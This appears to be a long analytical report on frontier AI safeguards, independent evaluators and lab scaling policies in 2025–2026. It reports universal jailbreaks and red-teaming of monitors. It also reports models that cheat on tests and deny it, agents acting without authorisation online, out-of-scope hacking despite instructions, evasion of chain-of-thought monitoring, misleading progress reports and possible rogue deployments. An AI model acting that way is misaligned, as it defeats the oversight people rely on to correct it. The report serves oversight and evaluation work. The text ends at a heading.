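Labs that sell access to a model rely on filters and on training the model to refuse harmful requests. By December 2025, the safeguards of every system that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. However, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. This would put off most casual users but probably not a determined group. The gain may not last, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

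Safeguards can also weaken from one model to the next. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its November system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that resistance to jailbreaks had declined in GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. The company responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse. Anthropic is more positive about the industry's record. In defending its revised policy, it notes that the stronger safeguards it switched on in May 2025 proved feasible, and that some other companies adopted similar filters against biological weapons.

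Both Astra models completed AISI's Zero Energy test without their safeguards, which shows how much the filters now have to block. According to the Turkish state broadcaster's report, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-launch version, that it had released the model with stricter safeguards, and that users need extra vetting for broader access. This is a reasonable answer about ordinary customers, but it means that protection depends mostly on the filters and the vetting.

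The test may overstate the danger to well-defended organisations. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the simulated network had no security team to respond to an attack, and that AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today.

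### Models that exceed their instructions

OpenAI says that safeguards for a model as good at hacking as Astra must address both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Government tests provide some of the best evidence on the second danger.

In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. AISI defines cheating as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means, such as exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the task. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

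Days later, AISI had an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that testers had deliberately given AI agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to see what the agents could do. From 25 to 28 July, across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, AISI counted 19 cases of agents acting without authorisation on the live internet, sometimes against real people and organisations. The agents failed, and AISI knows of no real harm, according to passages of its technical report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

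Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was responsible for the most serious case. OpenAI acknowledged two unauthorised actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, but stressed that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. AISI lists this lack of explicit instructions as a possible cause.

AISI's tests of Astra, published in September, suggest that unclear instructions do not fully explain its out-of-scope attacks. AISI ran the tests entirely in simulation, with Astra's filters against cyberattacks off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope,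 but Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

Unlike either older model, Astra often asked for permission first, but this is an improvement only if the model waits for a person to answer. Astra got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. One explanation is that OpenAI based part of its claim on its simulation of ordinary coding work, while AISI tested hacking. A model could behave better in everyday work but worse in the rarer situations where misbehaviour does the most damage. Astra is also more skilled, so it may complete attacks that Sol would have failed to complete. This can explain only part of the difference, because Astra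 also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often.

AISI says the main limitation of the tests is that Astra may have recognised the simulation. It notes that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block the behaviour tested. AISI thinks isolating and monitoring the model may also be necessary, but that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

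### Reading what a model writes to itself

Labs monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. If a model plans sabotage in writing, another AI system can flag the plan before the model carries it out. This safeguard depends on monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect a model's intentions from what the model writes and does.

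According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could control its written reasoning better and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors.

OpenAI was only somewhat alarmed because most of the evidence came from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text. A model that can't do this has to write out a complicated plan openly, so it can probably hide only sabotage that needs little written reasoning.

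AISI's findings on cheating weaken OpenAI's first reason. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, which did not tell the models to hide anything, the models often cheated without reasoning about it in their chain of thought. A monitor that read only the chain of thought would have missed those cases.

The trend continued in November, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It was also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to fix this, and expects that monitoring written reasoning will soon have little value where it matters, if it hasn't already lost that value. He grants that, for now, monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they also watch the model's actions. OpenAI says that preserving monitorability is a core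 goal of its research, and that its results show the need for ways to audit alignment without relying on the chain of thought. Safety reviews that rely on a model's written reasoning are therefore using evidence that has become less trustworthy over two successive releases.

### Controlling systems smarter than people

The index's reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit safety strategy for systems smarter than people. The three companies scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan sensible but entirely inadequate.

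Little had changed since the previous edition. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that none of the eight companies reviewed had a robust strategy either. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, wanted proof that companies could cut the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he compared to the standard for nuclear reactors. He complained that companies instead admit to risks such as one in ten. That figure may refer to the total risk over many years, but even spread evenly over 50 years, it would come to about one in 500 a year, some 200,000 times Russell's limit. No lab could show that it met his limit with today's methods, so his demand amounts to an argument against building such systems yet.

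SaferAI's researchers found the same gap in the frameworks. They looked for assurance processes, meaning measures that give positive evidence that a model won't escape control. These were the weakest part of how companies treat risk, with a median score of 6%. OpenAI scored highest with 30%, partly for describing what such evidence should establish, for example that a model can't carry out tasks autonomously. Google DeepMind stated that it was researching how to handle models at its highest level of misalignment risk, but it set no limit on how much of that risk it would accept, because it regards its misalignment thresholds as exploratory.

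### Does detecting misbehaviour prevent it?

The index's reviewers disagreed about how far research on detecting misbehaviour can make up for a missing plan. Much of the labs' safety research looks for signs of trouble, either by reading a model's reasoning or through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. One reviewer argued that "detection is not prevention", that interpretability is expected to catch most problems when it would need to catch all of them, and that it draws attention away from how people use a model. Other reviewers gave labs credit for this kind of research. The index takes a middle position in its advice to Anthropic, which is to treat prevention as seriously as interpretability and detection.

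Another reviewer doubted that alignment could be the main safeguard. Some of the worst harms so far, such as chatbots that encouraged suicidal users and models that helped with cyberattacks, arguably came from systems that were too eager to please. OpenAI disagrees, calling alignment its primary means of preventing misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer.

Whether detection prevents harm depends on what the lab does after an alarm. Suppose a model repeatedly attempts sabotage, and a monitor has a 95% chance of catching and blocking each attempt. If the lab withdraws the model at the first alarm, the chance that any sabotage gets through is 5%, because the first attempt would have to slip past. If the lab just blocks each attempt it catches and puts the model back to work, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through. If the monitor's success rate falls to 70%,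 the chances are 30% with withdrawal and over 99% without it. The reviewers who value detection are right if the lab is willing to withdraw a model it wants to use, but declining monitorability makes detection less effective even then.

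## How much can reviewers see, and who controls what they publish?

Reviewers can influence only the decisions they have evidence about. A reviewer who receives only the finished model can advise on its release, but can't judge how the lab trained it. For example, a model might sabotage 2% of its coding tasks during training, and the lab might penalise it whenever a monitor flags sabotage. The finished model may have stopped sabotaging its work, or it may have learned to sabotage it in ways the monitor misses. A reviewer with only the model could easily mistake one for the other, but a reviewer who has read the training records would know to look for hidden sabotage.

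The questions METR wants evaluators to ask all require this kind of access. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which METR published in October 2026, recommends that evaluators analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. It also recommends that they assess whether the developer's own AI agents could get away with serious harm, and estimate how much automation is speeding up capability growth inside the company. The answers are in incident logs, monitoring systems and research data that customers don't see.

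### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced three levels of access for outside evaluators. CNA and the Clubic article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe the terms.

| Tier | Access | Control over publication | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | What Anthropic chooses to provide for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
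| Middle | More information | The evaluator decides, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Newer partners generally start with less of both while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. This is a sensible precaution, but it also lets the company under review decide when its reviewers can publish freely.

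METR's six staff have company laptops, desks in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (their internal design). Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work with other companies. It says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

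The architecture could matter for safety. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, reviewers would learn less from reading its chain of thought. METR might notice this without being able to see the design change that caused it.

The six also can't share their work with the rest of METR, even with researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. METR already had such rules, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Labs have some reason to ask for these rules. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

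### Who edits the findings

In September Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. One of them said that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October, a week before it announced the tiers.

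Both companies dispute this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators, as the lowest tier now provides. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports, and said that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a type of contract that labs already use with some evaluators, which can bar them from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Such terms are ordinary in supplier contracts, but here the confidential information may be the evidence that a model is dangerous.

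The negotiators also discussed having lab employees observe the embedded teams at work. This might prevent leaks but would make it harder for staff to criticise their employer. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and any limits on access.

Under the terms announced the next day, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the material. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's post on both points.

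Press accounts differ on what Anthropic can redact. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, a retelling of a TechCrunch story, lists customer data, legal advice and model architecture as redactable. CNA and Infobae list the same three as material METR can't see. If these were the only categories, Anthropic would have little to redact, because METR wouldn't see them anyway. Anthropic has also described details of its training and computing power as commercially sensitive, so it may well be able to redact those too. Such details are among the best evidence of how fast a lab is progressing.

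When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the unredacted original and assessed the scope of the cuts and Anthropic's stated reasons for them. Such an assessment tells readers that material is missing and whether an informed outsider objects to the cuts, but not whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion. Readers of METR's heavily redacted November report on Anthropic, from a separate project, had this problem.

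### OpenAI's visits and the other labs

OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reported that OpenAI had not yet presented a plan for doing so. OpenAI seems not to have announced one by early December, though it has allowed visits.

The best-documented visits followed the Hugging Face break-in in July, when two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, went to OpenAI to investigate how its agents had behaved. According to Reuters, they planned to stay two days but needed six, spread over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only for the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. They praised the access they eventually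 got, but they would have based their report on incomplete records if they had missed the gaps or left after two days as planned. Resident evaluators can search for missing records themselves, if their tools give them access.

OpenAI later allowed a METR employee and a Redwood employee to spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors its agents for misbehaviour. The results, published on 22 October, included several vulnerabilities that were new to OpenAI or to the field. Anthropic had hosted a similar three-week exercise by one METR employee, who also found several new vulnerabilities, and those results were published in March. The two companies are fairly close on this kind of targeted testing, but they differ in that METR now has a permanent presence at Anthropic.

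Google and Meta have taken part in one joint exercise with Anthropic and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), all four companies let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' chains of thought and examine unpublished evidence about how the companies control their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. METR says the companies could then decide which unpublished evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control over the report itself.

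METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from this exercise that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. Tests of public models could not have supported this finding. METR expected such deployments to become considerably harder to shut down within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

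xAI has allowed less, as far as the public record goes. METR's *Featured Research* lists it among the companies that have given METR access to models and free tokens (the units in which companies meter use of a model). It is absent from the list of companies that have worked with METR on pilot risk assessments, which includes Amazon as well as the four above. xAI, Google and Meta all signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, which commits companies to independent evaluation. The accord fills one page and doesn't specify what evaluators may see or publish, so a company could probably comply by giving a consultant a login.

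Less is public about the terms on which government institutes get access. The UK institute can test OpenAI's models without their cyber filters and publish awkward results, such as Astra's out-of-scope attacks. But these tests can't show what went wrong inside the company during training.

### Who pays

Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. It defines independence as owning no stake in the company and not depending on it for money or operations. Yet Anthropic is directly paying Accenture, the consulting firm it chose in September as its first embedded evaluator.

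Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the money as building capacity in independent evaluation, while Accenture describes it as investment in AI safety, a much broader category. Neither figure is a budget for examining Anthropic. Still, $200 million a year from each company would be a lot of money in this field. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months.

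Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture to sell its AI model, Claude, to large companies, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. A report that scared corporate customers away from Claude would hurt Accenture's sales. Faculty, the Accenture business that will do the evaluating, has experience testing models for leading labs, and its staff may be scrupulous. But a financial auditor that had a similar joint venture with its client would struggle to persuade investors that its audit was independent.

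Anthropic concedes this is not a good permanent arrangement. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that the company wants long-term funding to come from governments or a pooled fund. If labs paid into a shared fund and someone else chose the evaluators, no lab could cut off funding to an evaluator that criticized it. Until then, Anthropic plans to try several funding arrangements, including one in which METR uses its own money.

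METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It relies on donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, though it accepts free access and tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that METR is too close to Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. Those ties could make METR more sympathetic to Anthropic than to its rivals, but they are less likely to make it complacent about risk, since people in that movement tend to worry about AI more than most.

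Dependence on access is a bigger problem than money. METR can't assess a lab that won't let it in, and every lab knows this. METR and Redwood acknowledged that concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced their judgement calls when they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. They also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. When the report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader argued that it wasn't independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse future access if it disliked the result.

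METR and Redwood reply that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, and they stand by their findings. Their candour makes the reply more credible, but it doesn't show how the report would have read if they had not needed to be invited back. There is some evidence that METR can criticise a lab without losing access. In May it publicly faulted Anthropic's argument about automated research, and by October it had desks in the company's offices. But by then Anthropic was also asking the industry to admit evaluators, so removing METR would have been embarrassing. A lab that hadn't asked for this might tolerate less criticism.

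### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to catch dangerous bets before they harm the public. The comparison is a good argument for embedding reviewers in labs, because labs also know more about their models than anyone else, and much of the risk arises before a product reaches customers.

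Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect, and the largest difference is authority. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can order it to change its behaviour. Anthropic chose METR and invited it in. METR can't give the company orders, although proposals to require embedded evaluators by law might change this.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its findings. Examiners usually keep theirs confidential, partly to avoid causing a run on the bank. METR's influence therefore depends on whether anyone outside the company cares about what it publishes, and on whether it publishes before the decision it objects to is final.

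### Can six people audit a frontier lab?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks METR's six reviewers can't cover all the material they receive. In comments collected by Global Security Mag, he points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and procedures examined over decades. METR's six get as much material as employees do, including risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results, and they also have to design their own evaluations. Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up, and compares the result to security audits in which two people find real problems in the areas they had time to reach. He would still rather have the six reviewers than none.

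A small review team can expose a careless lab, but it can't certify that a careful one has made no grave mistake. Suppose a lab makes 400 decisions in a quarter that could affect safety, and six reviewers can examine 60 of them, chosen at random. If ten of the 400 are seriously wrong, the reviewers have about an 80% chance of finding at least one. If only one is wrong, they have a 15% chance of finding it. Tips from employees would improve these odds, which is one reason private interviews are worth insisting on.

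The strongest reply to Krell is that access has grown quickly. Before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, METR's predecessor could not test the final model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement from that period that it would also need to do its own fine-tuning (extra training of the model) before anyone could judge the risk reliably. By October 2025, METR was reviewing an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). The joint exercise with four labs followed in spring 2026. For about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR worked with Anthropic's internal research data, and the six residents arrived before that project ended.

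The number of evaluators has not grown as fast as their access, and Krell's test is whether Anthropic adds more as its models become more capable. Accenture's team should help, and Anthropic has started talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would check more decisions, but they would do less to fix the problem that Anthropic selects all the evaluators, unless some came from a body it didn't choose.

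### No evaluator can stop a release or a training run

None of these evaluators, embedded or not, has the power to block a release or halt training. At Anthropic, that power belongs to people within the company's own structure. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company's safety policy requires decisions on big advances in capability to pass through senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. In the same policy, Anthropic promises only to work towards comprehensive public review of risk reports by outsiders. It has also said that it will keep training and releasing frontier models while it works with evaluators.

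The other arrangements give outsiders no more power. The visitors from METR and Redwood had no vote at OpenAI, and the government institutes that test models by agreement with the labs can't block a launch either.

Embedded evaluators can, however, object earlier than other outsiders. Anthropic says they can "watch models take shape in training" and follow the decisions behind them, so METR's staff could warn a training team before a run begins, when the plan is easiest to change. If Anthropic went ahead anyway, METR could report this publicly, except for anything Anthropic was entitled to remove.

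## What have the labs promised to do when a review finds a problem?

No outside evaluator can stop a frontier lab, so a finding matters mainly when the lab has promised in advance to act on it. These promises are usually if-then commitments, in which a lab agrees to have safeguard Y in place if a model can do X. For instance, a lab might promise not to sell a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until its filters reliably block such requests. Because the rule applies only once a model has that capability, people who disagree about how soon that will happen can still agree on the rule, but a lab that commits early doesn't know what keeping the promise will require.

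### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting the idea in 2023, and that September Anthropic published the first company policy built on it, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

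When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped the rule would force its own teams to finish safeguards on time and encourage other companies to write similar rules. The second hope was partly met within months, as OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Governments then asked the rest of the industry to follow. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The strongest clause commits each company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the risks below those thresholds. This clause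 covers training as well as release and makes no exception for what rivals do. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them, and the signatories didn't agree on any penalty for breaking the promise.

Many companies were slow even to publish a framework. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with one nine months after the Paris deadline, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. The 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues graded had all signed in Seoul, which suggests that about eight of the 20 signatories had published nothing comparable. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging two of the original signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), to publish a full framework.

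*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a parallel set of promises in China. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Their pledges cover testing and repairs but include no promise to halt. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI went further in July 2025 with a framework in which crossing a "red line" can trigger limits on development or release, but they wrote it as a template for other organisations to adopt.

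### Anthropic's pause rule, before and after

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. Version 3, the February 2026 rewrite, changed the pause rule most. The table compares the wording of the first version and of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) with that of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

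| | 2023 and 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | 2023: to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". 2024: "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | To "delay AI development and deployment as needed" |
| When it applies | Anthropic's models have outgrown the safeguards it has in place | Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, and can't yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
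| What ends the delay | Anthropic puts the required safeguards in place | Anthropic can make that argument, or no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |

The new rule is narrow because "highly capable" refers only to automated AI research. A model that could stand in for one of the world's few leading bioweapons specialists, but could not automate AI research, would not trigger it. For such a model, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and recommends that the whole industry adopt something stricter, including security good enough to resist well-resourced thieves. The policy now separates Anthropic's own commitments from its industry recommendations throughout. Anthropic says it will aim to meet the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It sets public goals for improving its own safeguards in a separate roadmap and grades itself on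 them.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible main cause. Anthropic illustrates doubling with effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase, a year at double speed brings 81-fold, as much as two normal years. METR estimates that progress inside Anthropic has been running at 1.9 times the earlier rate, which is close to double. That doesn't establish whether the threshold has been met, because METR used a different measure and Anthropic must also compare the new rate with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.

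Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February. The July wording excludes a case that many people would expect it to include. Suppose progress on some index would have slowed from 16 points a year to 6 without help from AI, but AI keeps it at 16. Progress is then more than twice as fast as it would have been, but the threshold is not met because the overall rate has not risen. Anthropic reasons that if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, the trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate. It admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

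The condition about a lead limits how long a delay can last. Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model in January and needs 14 months to make it safe, while its nearest rival is ten months behind. The old rule would have required Anthropic to wait all 14 months, but the new one would require at most ten, and probably fewer, because Anthropic's lead would stop being significant before the rival caught up.

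Anthropic has also promised to match its competitors' standard, and to delay until it does, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise doesn't apply if even one of them falls short. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five would meet it would be only about a third.

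Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for changing the policy. In April 2026, after readers questioned the new text, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the promises don't cover. It was already free to pause, and the addition doesn't oblige it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei went a little further and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, though he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Actual delays can also depend on the company's discretion. On 30 November Anthropic put off its next model by six weeks, and Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson,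 2026).

### What an outside finding obliges Anthropic to do

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model, then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the risk anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it. This is a sensible safeguard because that argument is easy to abuse, but the executives who want to use the argument also judge how heavily their decision relies on it.

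Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers couldn't judge its conclusion. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic may have made its decision before they respond. The company wants to move towards finishing the outside review before it decides.

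The policy does not require Anthropic to act if the reviewers conclude that the company is wrong. The reviewers can publish their disagreement and recommend changes, and Anthropic hopes that their judgement will carry weight with the public and its staff. Its promises to delay depend on its own conclusions about its models and competitors, so METR's criticism in May of its argument on automated research did not trigger any of them.

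### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic mainly argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. It says that if one stops to build safeguards while others carry on without any, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research and influence policy. An executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

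Two practical problems made the old rule harder to defend. First, Anthropic found that its models often neared a threshold without clearly crossing it. By early 2026 they passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. Second, such trials take so long that a more powerful model is available by the time they end.

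The other problem was feasibility. RAND has described a level of protection meant to keep the most capable governments from stealing a model, and judged it "currently not possible". If a future ASL required that much protection, Anthropic would have had to stop until governments helped. It could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Instead it removed the requirement, which was more honest than quietly weakening it.

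Critics reply that Anthropic kept the rule while it was easy to follow and dropped it when it became a burden. Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that many now expect it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Critics also ask why any other lab should make a promise that Anthropic can't keep.

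The order of events gives the critics a good case. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before it built models at the current one. In May it activated ASL-3 for the first time and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but added that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently. Two weeks later it published version 3 of the policy.

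Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are good. For example, it narrowed the security standard because its main worry about biological weapons was that large numbers of users might get past the filters, and a dishonest employee does little to increase that risk. It also chose the more burdensome option at least once, when it activated ASL-3 as a precaution while still unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold.

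Anthropic's defenders can also point out that the rule was never absolute. The 2024 policy noted that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Critics can respond that the exception did not apply when Anthropic removed the rule, since the company wrote in 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". If Anthropic expected the exception to apply soon, it could have waited.

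The deeper disagreement is about how much one lab can influence the others. Amodei argues that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, other companies copy it to compete for staff and customers, and that this effect is very strong. If that were true of pausing, one lab's pause would put pressure on careless developers instead of letting them set the pace. Anthropic can answer that rivals copy cheap practices, such as filters, much more readily than they would copy an expensive halt. That is plausible, but it means competition for staff and customers does least to spread safe practices when the danger, and the cost of avoiding it, is greatest.

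### OpenAI

OpenAI's rule has two levels, High and Critical, and the safeguards required at High depend on the danger. The analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists them. A model rated High in biology needs tighter security and, before outsiders can use it, protections against misuse. A model rated High in hacking needs both, and probably also protections against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A model rated High in AI self-improvement needs only tighter security. So if a model made OpenAI's researchers much more productive, the rule would require the company to secure it better but not to delay using it to build the next one.

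OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) extends its rule to development at the Critical level. The company had not specified adequate safeguards for that level when it published the framework, which requires it to halt further development until it has. This is a real constraint on paper, but only OpenAI can lift it, by writing the missing standard and deciding that it has met it.

That question became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was by then preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI was therefore revising the standard while deciding whether a model met it, though rewriting rules after an incident may well make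 them stricter.

OpenAI's board can reverse the executives' decisions, including any that overrule the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also stated in April 2025 that it may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, say publicly that it is adjusting, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, which is a very low standard if the rival has almost none. This exception is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because it applies only after a rival has released a system.

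### Google DeepMind and Meta

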